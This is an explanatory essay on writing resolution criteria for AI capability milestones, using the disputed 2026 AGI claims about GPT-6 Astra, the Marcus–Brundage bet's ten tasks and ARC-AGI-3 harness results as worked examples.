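# Turning vague AI capability milestones into testable tasks: resolution criteria and how they go wrong

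## What it takes to make a loose AI milestone checkable

An AI capability *milestone* is a stated level of AI ability that people expect to see, bet on, or use as a trigger for action. Most milestones are worded in everyday language, such as "write a screenplay without errors", "pass as human in conversation", or "artificial general intelligence". This wording works well enough while the ability is far off. Once a system comes close, someone has to decide whether it has reached the milestone, and people who agreed on the wording often find that they had different tests in mind. Making a milestone checkable means agreeing beforehand on a written test that is detailed enough for a stranger to apply.

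In September 2026 two executives announced a milestone without any such test. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived."

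The AGI Society, a research association, responded to both claims within the week. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", and points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The society cites Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* for the quote, but in that transcript he says more vaguely that the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but his reported remarks fit the society's account better. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, as Siegler relays in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), a "mission concept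 or spiritual concept".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and that this was "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten criteria and agreed on eight as the threshold, and Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two.

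The AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, the Lovelace Test (can a system originate something its designers cannot account for?), the Coffee Test (can a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen?), the Employment Test (can it do the jobs people get paid for?) and more recent benchmarks. OpenAI had published scores for Astra ranging from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step office workflows. For many of the older tests, nobody had tried Astra, and on the imitation game and the Lovelace Test the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The society also declined to credit Astra with OpenAI's newly proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof still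 awaited independent scrutiny, and by OpenAI's account a stronger internal model had produced it, with Astra used only afterwards to formalise and check it. None of the tests is generally accepted, so even a full set of results would not have settled the argument.

### The working vocabulary

An *operationalisation* replaces a loose phrase with a task, conditions and a pass mark that someone can check. Turing's 1950 paper is the classic case. As Brockman retells it in the Stratechery interview, Turing found "intelligent" too ill-defined to argue about, so he asked instead whether a person could tell a machine from a human by talking to it. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for which facts count as a yes and which as a no. The *resolver* is the person, panel, platform or program that applies those rules and gives the verdict.

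In September there was no referee. Fortune (2026) reported that one supporter, a crypto executive, called Huang the "most credible referee", while Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He did, because Nvidia had invested $30bn in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web, and was about to sell it more chips. This incentive makes Huang a poor choice of referee, though it does not make his claim false.

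A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the ability people care about, and *validity* is how well passing the test indicates that ability. Much of the dispute over AGI is about validity. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final classifications often matched, but where the evidence was thin, people held back and the models still gave confident answers. A test that scored only the classifications would have missed this difference. The objection is a good one, but a resolver sees only what a system does, so anyone who suspects that a system passed without the intended ability has to devise a task on which systems with and without it would behave differently.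 In the news example, asking for confidence revealed the difference.

An *edge case* is an outcome that the criteria do not clearly count as success or failure. Astra's result on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 would have been an edge case for a bet that some model would score 90%, because Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the *harness*. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and gives it tools.

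Anyone who bets on AI needs such criteria. So do forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which score many people's predictions against a single verdict, and prediction markets, where traders buy shares that pay out if the answer is yes. Prize-givers need them to know when to pay. Companies also write capability thresholds into safety rules and contracts. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a "critical" level for cyber ability, which a model reaches, roughly, if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level and, Fried reported, limited access to its strongest cyber capabilities at launch to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's opinion on AGI, by contrast, had no consequences. An agreement with Microsoft had once made AGI a contractual trigger, but he told reporters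 that the term no longer had that role.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts test whether a question is clear enough to answer by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the world, past and future, but will not make judgements of her own. Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who gave decision analysis its name, made her a standard figure in the field. A question passes if she can say yes or no straight away, and fails if she has to ask what it means. Even "Will oil cost more than $80 on 1 March?" fails, because she would have to ask which grade of oil, which exchange and what hour.

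"AGI has arrived" isn't checkable, because even someone who knew everything Astra will ever do couldn't say whether it was true. Adding a number isn't enough alone to fix this. In the same post, Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "100K+" of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVLink72, and The Next Web noted that this could mean racks or chips. Each rack holds 72 chips, so 100,000 racks would contain 7.2 million chips, while 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks. Huang almost certainly meant chips, but a reader needs outside knowledge to see that. R&D World reported Brockman's estimate in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. That figure has a worse problem, because no one knows what it is a percentage of.

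One of Brockman's softer remarks comes closer to passing the clairvoyant test. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* quotes his guess that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to about now. The clairvoyant could look up what people will think in 2028 if the question specified whose opinions count and how large a majority is needed. But her answer would be about how people use the word "AGI" rather than about machines.

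Now try "pass as human in conversation". The clairvoyant knows every conversation that any machine will ever hold. Suppose she knows that thousands of customers will chat for a minute with a support bot and take it for a clerk, and also that one specialist, given a whole evening and leave to ask anything, would unmask every system of the year. Which of these facts settles it? She would have to ask:

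- Who judges, and do the judges know that the other party may be a machine?
- How long do they talk, and do they type, speak or appear on video?
- Does each judge compare a machine with a person, or meet one party alone?
- Must the machine resemble a fluent adult, or would a child or a beginner in the language do?
- How many judges must it fool, and how often?
- Does "pass" mean that a system has done this in a trial, or that it would if somebody ran one?

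The question of what "can" means comes up for every capability milestone. The word describes what would happen under certain conditions, and people will argue about the conditions. Most working criteria therefore replace the ability with an event, requiring that a system did a specified thing in front of specified witnesses by a specified date.

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still leave a real resolver without the evidence to answer it. The clairvoyant would know whether Astra, connected to a robot, could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but anyone else would need the robot, the kitchen and someone willing to pay for the trial.

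### Clear criteria and relevant criteria

Each answer to the clairvoyant's queries makes the question clearer, but it may also move the question away from what people wanted to know. Suppose the criteria require a machine to hold a five-minute typed chat with each of 100 adult judges and be mistaken for a person by at least 50 of them. The clairvoyant can say whether a machine will meet these criteria, but her answer would tell little to someone who wanted to know whether a machine could keep up a friendship by letter for a year.

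In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman gave Huang a very clear criterion when he asked how soon an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported his reply: "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang added that the company need not keep its value, because "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." According to R&D World, he had in mind an app that goes viral and then dies away; he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building an Nvidia at zero. An app like that could satisfy the *letter* of the criterion (what the words literally require) without satisfying its *spirit* (what its author meant to find out). Fridman could have required the company to hold its value for three years. That would rule out a brief success, but it would delay the verdict by three years, and the criterion would still measure success in business, which may not require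 the full range of human abilities.

OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This is close to what many people care about, but the clairvoyant can't always tell whether an AI meets the definition, because it doesn't specify how to measure "most". If jobs done at a computer accounted for 40% of the hours worked in an economy and 55% of the wages, an AI that outperformed people at all of those jobs and no others would meet the definition by wages but not by hours.

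Forrester, a consultancy, deserves some credit for publishing its AGI criteria in August 2025, a year before it needed them. It looks for self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and it divides AGI into four stages, the first of which is only "competent". Forrester used these criteria to declare in September 2026 that AGI was here, but its scoring shows how much the criteria left to judgement. It put Astra "just barely" over the threshold on two of the three capabilities and called the third "the thin leg". Its definition of the first stage also requires a system to carry out interrelated tasks over days, which the published scoring doesn't address.

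Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 is a more systematic attempt to keep both clarity and relevance. It splits general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty with unpublished tasks, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and see where the system falls within the spread of human results. Each comparison can be as precise as a resolver wants, and the breadth of the list guards against mistaking a system that is brilliant at one thing for a generally intelligent one. But somebody has to build ten sets of tests and recruit the people, and every test is still a proxy whose validity is open to doubt. The result is also a profile rather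 than a yes or a no, so bettors have to decide in advance how to count a system that, for example, beats the median adult on nine faculties and fails on the tenth.

### Why the quarrels come late

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that disputes over a definition grow as the threshold gets closer. The September dispute fits this pattern. Ten years earlier, Forrester's criteria and those of Marcus and Brundage would have given the same answer for every existing system, so nobody had reason to choose between them, but they gave opposite answers for Astra. On this view, a loud argument over a definition is weak evidence that the threshold is close.

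The rival view is that the concept of AGI was never coherent, and that getting closer to it has only exposed the problem. Hindustan Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch, and Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept neither account. They hold that AGI meant flexible competence across many environments, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years until people weakened it for commercial reasons.

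One way to tell these apart is to wait. If Irving is right, the argument should die down once systems are well past every serious definition, much as nobody now disputes that computers beat people at chess. If the concept is incoherent, some of the disagreement will remain however much systems improve. Either way, drafters should write criteria early, while nobody can yet tell which wording will favour whom.

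### The order of work

Drafting follows a rough order because each step depends on earlier ones. The first step is to work out exactly what the milestone phrase claims. The second is to specify the system, including its harness, its budget and any human help allowed. The third is to set a *pass mark*, the score, error rate or comparison with people that counts as success, which means little until the first two steps are done. A comparison with people needs a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group on the same task under stated conditions. Sometimes an existing contest or exam supplies both the task and the pass mark.

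Once the test is chosen, the drafter picks a resolver and then reads the whole draft as an opponent would, looking for ways to pass without the ability. One common way is *contamination*, where the model has trained on the test items or their answers. Edge cases will still turn up, so the criteria need a rule for handling them. That rule should cover when to allow *annulment*, which closes a question without a yes or no because nobody can apply its criteria fairly. Each of these steps needs more care when a safety rule or a payment depends on the result, because at least one party will have a reason to contest it.

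## Reading the phrase: what exactly is being claimed

A milestone phrase often makes several claims at once, and each may need a different kind of evidence. The first step in drafting is to go through the phrase word by word and separate these claims. For example, in "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", "reliably" describes how often a system succeeds, "bug-free" describes what the finished code must not contain, and the line count sets the size of the job. One flawless program of 12,000 lines would show that a system can write bug-free code at that size, but not that it does so reliably.

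The example comes from a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, the source of the ten criteria that Marcus cited against Huang in September 2026. It is good for practice because two people who disagreed about AI wrote it together and then amended the wording in public.

### The terms of the bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) sets out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Brundage. If AI systems can perform eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both also pledged to donate their own sums even if they win, so charities get $22,000 either way and the winner chooses which ones.

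Brundage is risking $20,000 to gain $2,000, so the bet favours him only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

A panel of judges, whom both Marcus and Brundage must accept, will decide the bet. The judges have broad discretion, may consult anyone and can take months to decide. Marcus had proposed most of the tasks in earlier essays. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robot hardware.

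### Six kinds of claim

An *existence* claim is that some system has done the task at least once. One well-documented success proves it, and no number of failures disproves it. The bet as a whole has this form, since it begins "If there exist AI systems that can perform". An existence claim is stronger when a single system must do all the tasks. "There is a system that can learn almost any game" requires much more than "for almost any game, there is a system that can learn it", which a developer could make true by building a separate program for each game. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. The AGI Society made a similar distinction in September, when it declined to count a proof by another OpenAI model as an ability of Astra's.

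*Reliability* is a matter of success rates, so the evidence has to be a series of attempts under the same conditions, with the failures counted too. Only two of the ten tasks, reading novels and writing code, include the word "reliably". A reader who commented on the bet pointed out that a system might produce a single legal brief without invented cases by fluke, and its developer could then show the judges that one. The judges can use their discretion to demand more, but the task's wording doesn't require them to.

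Words such as "almost any" and "arbitrary" are claims of *breadth*. To test breadth, someone other than the developer should draw a sample of tasks from a defined range, preferably after the developer has finished the system. "Almost any" allows some failures, while "arbitrary", taken strictly, allows none. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that people who announce AGI usually err on breadth by treating success on particular, often well-known tasks as proof of flexible competence in unfamiliar ones.

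A claim of absence, such as "without errors", is hard to verify because a checker can only look for errors and fail to find any. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how thorough the search is. A search for invented legal cases can be complete, since a clerk can look up every citation, but a search for bugs usually can't be, because most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. Longer programs are also less likely to be free of bugs. If a system writes 99% of its 100-line blocks without a bug, and bugs in different blocks are independent, the chance that all 100 blocks of a 10,000-line program are bug-free is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

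"Oscar-caliber" is a comparison, so it needs a reference group and a way of measuring against it. The definition has to settle whether the group is winners or nominees, and whether matching those from a weak year is enough. Adjectives such as "engaging" and "persuasive" are also comparisons, but with the reference group left out. One reader suggested giving judges unfamiliar books, some by AI and some by prizewinners, and asking which were written by AI. That test would be easy to score, but it measures whether a book reads like a human's, which is a lower standard because most human books don't win prizes.

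Finally, "with little or no human involvement" is a claim about *autonomy*. Judges can't check this from the finished work alone, so they would need a record of what people contributed, kept from the start. They would also need to decide whether borderline help counts as involvement. For example, an editor who reads 500 machine-written novels and submits the best has written none of it, but she has done some of the selecting that novelists normally do themselves.

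### The ten tasks, sorted

Marcus and Brundage say four of their tasks are what one might expect of ordinary adults, two are expert work, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The levels in the table follow the order of their list.

| Task | Human level | Claims in the wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an unseen mainstream film, summarise it and answer questions | Ordinary adult | Breadth; absence (no spoilers, nothing made up) | Answers about new films that the judges choose |
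| 2. Read new mainstream novels and answer questions about them | Ordinary adult | Reliability; breadth; comparison ("clear to ordinary people") | Share of good answers across many novels, next to ordinary readers' |
| 3. Write brief biographies and obituaries | Ordinary adult | Comparison (*New York Times* obituaries); absence (no obvious hallucinations) | Blind ratings and a fact-check |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Breadth | Timed play on a sample of new games of many types |
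| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs | Expert | Absence (no invented cases); comparison (implied) | A look-up of every citation; blind ratings by lawyers |
| 6. Write bug-free code of over 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or with a non-expert user | Expert | Reliability; absence; autonomy (no expert help) | Many projects, each with heavy testing |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Top | Comparison; autonomy | At least one book of each kind, rated blind; a log of human help |
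| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Top | Comparison; autonomy | Blind ratings; a log of human help |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Top | Comparison; autonomy | Experts' view of the discovery's importance; a log of human help |
| 10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Top | Breadth | A sample of papers from different fields |

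Sorting the claims doesn't remove all the vagueness. Task 6 also excludes "gluing together code from existing libraries", though nearly all modern software uses libraries. A commenter added that 10,000 lines is a poor measure of difficulty because an operating system kernel is much harder to write than a blogging site, and a line of Prolog can do far more than a line of Cobol.

A subtler problem with Task 1 is that people disagree about films. A commenter asked what a machine should say about whether the killer Anton Chigurh murders the wife in *No Country for Old Men*. The bettors' side replied that a great answer would be "hard to say", with considerations in each direction. Another reader considered the murder certain, because Chigurh checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves the house, and thought that an AI that missed this was "certainly not AGI". One of these judges would therefore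 pass an answer that the other would fail. A drafter could avoid this by asking only questions on which, say, 90% of human viewers agree, but this would exclude many of the questions that require the most understanding.

### How the authors repaired their wording

Two of the tasks needed repairs. The first version of task 3 didn't say how long "brief" was, and a two-sentence biography contains very little to get wrong. Marcus and Brundage added that both the biographies and the obituaries must match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*. The length requirement makes the ban on hallucinations a more meaningful test, and anyone can look up the newspaper's pieces for comparison. But the amendment also made the task harder. It is still in the ordinary-adult group, though few ordinary adults could write an obituary to that standard.

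They left one confusing clause unchanged. The texts must be free of "obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources", and a reader wondered how a system could write an obituary without using any sources. The clause was presumably meant to define "hallucination". "Every factual claim must have a reliable source" would have been clearer, though also stricter, since "obvious" allows small mistakes.

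Task 10 needed more work. Mathematicians write proofs in prose and leave many steps to the reader. *Formalising* a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that software can check every step. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* explains that Lean proofs rely heavily on Mathlib, a big library of results already proved. A paper takes much more work to formalise if it cites a theorem missing from such a library, because someone has to formalise that theorem first, along with whatever it depends on. Formalising an "arbitrary" proof might therefore take a few pages of new code or require formalising a whole field.

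The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of this challenge, and he and Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it, worked out a softer version. The judges would use only papers whose cited theorems and definitions are already in formal libraries or can be reached from them by reading at most N more pages. A system would have to succeed on 20 out of 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics. Nobody could finish testing a claim about all proofs, but someone can test this sample in full. However, a system that fails on one paper in ten would still get a perfect score about 12% of the time.

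The new version also has gaps. The published terms listed the page limit, N, as "TBA", and a 10-page limit would set a very different test from a 1,000-page limit. Nobody has said who picks the papers. Some published proofs contain mistakes, and a faithful conversion of a wrong proof won't pass the checker. Because the pass mark is 20 out of 20, one such paper in the sample could make a perfect system fail, unless the judges let it repair the argument or swap the paper for another. The drafters could have fixed this by adding a sentence that gave the judges a reserve list of papers.

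### Feasible or demonstrated

Marcus and Brundage deliberately based their criteria on whether AI could do each task, rather than on whether a particular event happened. Their judges must decide whether each task was "technically feasible" by the end of 2027 with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of effort per task.

This rule makes sense because companies build what they can sell, and there may be little money in an AI that writes obituaries or discusses film plots. If the rule required a demonstration, Marcus could win because nobody had tried to build such a system, and the result would reflect the market more than AI's abilities. The budget keeps Brundage from claiming that a task was feasible for a company willing to spend $10 billion on it.

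The drawback is that the judges may have to decide what would have happened if a competent team had spent the money. A success within the budget settles the question, but a failure doesn't, because a better team might have succeeded. If nobody has tried, the judges can only reason from neighbouring results, which is where a sceptic and an enthusiast are most likely to disagree. They could order trials instead, but the outcome only decides who directs $22,000, and trials of all ten tasks at the full budget would cost $10 million in computing and take 100 person-weeks, or about two years of one person's work.

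A cheaper compromise would be to let either side commission a trial within the budget and to count a task as unmet if nobody has demonstrated it. Because the judges can take their time, the trials could run in early 2028 on models that existed on 31 December 2027, if the developers still offered them. This would remove most of the guesswork, but Brundage would have to pay for the trials because he needs the successes.

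The budget is also hard to reconcile with tasks 7 to 9, which allow "little or no human involvement", because ten person-weeks is enough time to edit a novel heavily. The sensible reading is that people may spend those weeks setting the system up but may not shape the book itself. That distinction is fairly easy to apply to a program that runs without intervention once started, but much harder to apply if an engineer reads each draft and adjusts the instructions.

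### What eight out of ten requires

To win the bet, Brundage needs AI to master eight of the ten tasks, which is harder than it sounds because only six are at the ordinary or expert level. Even if AI masters all six, he needs two of the four at the top, plus one more for each of the easier six that it fails.

Unlike tasks 7 to 9, task 10 has a result that a computer can check, so no one needs to judge its literary or scientific merit. If AI manages task 10 and the first six, Brundage is still one short of the eight he needs. He therefore needs at least one of the remaining three: a pair of Pulitzer-calibre books, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. If the other seven tasks were certain and these three were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 55% to give him the 91% chance of winning that his odds imply.

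This explains how forecasters could be optimistic about the tasks but doubtful of Brundage's chances. On the same Metaculus page, they gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would formalise arbitrary proofs by then. Those questions allowed two more years and also didn't require a masterpiece.

It also limits what a win for Marcus would mean. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and some early readers of the bet thought the same of tasks 7 to 9. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They did not agree that fewer would be evidence against it, which would be an odd standard given that hardly any human could pass tasks 7 to 9. The bet works well as a sufficient condition for AGI, but Marcus treated its tasks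 as something closer to a necessary condition when he used them to rebut Huang.

### Where the bet stood in late 2026

Marcus forecast in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. Jessica Taylor judged the forecast correct in her annual review, *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task.

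On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks. He had not tested Astra but wanted to see whether it could make progress. Within days, according to Diario TI, he was conceding it one or two. His original statement is about what AI systems have done, whereas the judges must decide what they could do for a million dollars, so the statement could be accurate even if several tasks already count as met.

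Task 4 has some direct evidence. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar to the models and come without instructions, and the AGI Society notes that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This supports the claim about learning quickly more than it supports "almost any". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the benchmark's organisers stress that its closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. A sprawling role-playing game or a contest against human opponents would test other things. For legal briefs, the same article quotes an executive at Harvey, a legal AI company, who said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra approached legal work like "a discerning lawyer", but that testimonial has little bearing on whether every case Astra cites is real.

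The evidence is strongest for task 10. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that agents directed by its staff had formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. That theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

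These projects show that AI systems can formalise major results at large scale. Task 10 has no autonomy clause, so human direction doesn't disqualify them, and the labour looks modest. One researcher for 11 days is under two person-weeks, and three people working throughout Axiom's 24 days would come to just over 10. But each company chose its own theorem, and two famous results may not represent 20 papers from different fields. A topology paper that argues from pictures may be harder to convert than a longer one in algebra. Still, it is hard to believe that systems which can formalise 15,000 pages of group theory would fail on most ordinary papers whose background is already in the library. They are less certain to get all 20 right. Axiom's agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, and the 20-out-of-20 rule doesn't account for errors in the papers themselves.

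The formalisations may also change which papers the test can sample. If the new code counts as an "existing library", papers that rely on the classification become eligible, though they were not when Litt and Davis settled the wording. Drafters who tie a test to an outside resource should name a version and a date.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is weaker evidence for task 10 than it might seem, because task 10 is about converting proofs that people have already written and this one was new. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Singal reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in it a day later. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

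It matters more for task 9, where almost every word could decide the verdict. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a theorem can be a "Nobel-caliber scientific discovery", and also whether it was "paradigm-shifting". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but observed that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics. His main objection concerns autonomy, because Alpöge guided the work extensively for months and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Singal writes that Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit than he took for himself.

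The Clay Mathematics Institute has a similar problem with its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to pay. Marcus and Brundage at least included a condition on human help, but they didn't say how to measure it.

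With a year to go, a discovery looks like Brundage's best route to an eighth task. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote in late November that AIs remain remarkably bad at writing, which is a bad sign for the books and the screenplay. He reported in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and he thought the share should have been over 95%. As he reports it, the forecast sets no condition on human help. A discovery made the way Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis could therefore make the forecast correct and still leave the panel arguing over whether the human help counted as "little or no".

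## Fixing the system, tools, budget and human help allowed

"An AI can do X" is an incomplete claim until someone says which AI, running in what software, on what budget and with how much human help. Changing any of these can greatly change the result. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, with the same model playing the same puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, ran both tests.

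### Which model, and how many

The first choice is whether the model must be publicly released. If it must, doubters can run it themselves, and the result applies to tools people can use. Internal models are often stronger, so a question about the limits of AI should probably allow them, but then outsiders have to rely on the developer's account. One compromise is to allow an internal model if an independent body ran the test. This can delay resolution. ARC Prize, for example, allows itself up to 30 days after a model's release to publish results, so a model released in mid-December might have no official score until after a year-end deadline.

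The name "GPT-6" isn't specific enough either. It covers three models (Astra, Sol and Luna), each with several settings for how much it reasons before answering. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score for the whole family.

A claim about generality requires the same model and settings on every task, but a claim about which jobs people could automate can allow a different system for each job. Some harnesses make it unclear what counts as one system. In one built by the company Symbolica, a top-level model doesn't play the game directly but delegates to subagents, which send back short summaries. It seems fair to count this as one system as long as no person decides which agent handles which game.

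### Two harnesses for one test

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player uses a few keys and clicks to work through levels that get harder.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, and thinking doesn't count as an action. To score each level, divide the baseline by the player's count and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 50 scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels carry more weight.

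A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would therefore score 62.7%, so that score doesn't mean a system solved 62.7% of the games. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, so most of the lost points probably come from levels it never finished.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. After each move, the model keeps any notes it wrote in its reply but loses its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features. With each new request, Astra gets its earlier reasoning back in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older parts, a process OpenAI calls "compaction".

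The table shows Astra's score and the cost of a full run at each level of reasoning effort. The runs used the 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the developers' servers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
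| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Each headline score is the best of six, and the two come from different settings. With a pass mark of 99%, Astra would pass at one of twelve settings. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so luck may explain some of the small differences between the adapter scores, but it can't explain the gap between the harnesses. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that keeping a good record of the game also matters a lot.

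OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the 25 public games once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. The official harness then also dropped the oldest messages when a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so this left room for at most 42 frames, and one late level in a public game takes people about 50 actions. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same effect.

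The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in July and scored only 38.3%, so the harness alone doesn't explain Astra's score. The article is right, though, that people were comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7%.

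### Which harness is the right one?

ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

This division is sensible, but neither harness is neutral. OpenAI trains its models to rely on earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness takes away something they normally have. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. But the adapter makes it harder to tell whether one company has a better model or just better memory software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, distinguished in July between harnesses custom-made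 for it and general settings that any customer can switch on, and he wanted the settings and costs reported with the score. The adapter is acceptable by that standard, because OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products.

The adapter is the better choice for a question about whether AI can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, while the Standard harness is better for a bet on which company has the strongest model.

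### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Around ten people tried each game, for the first time and without instructions. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. With the adapter harness at max effort, Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

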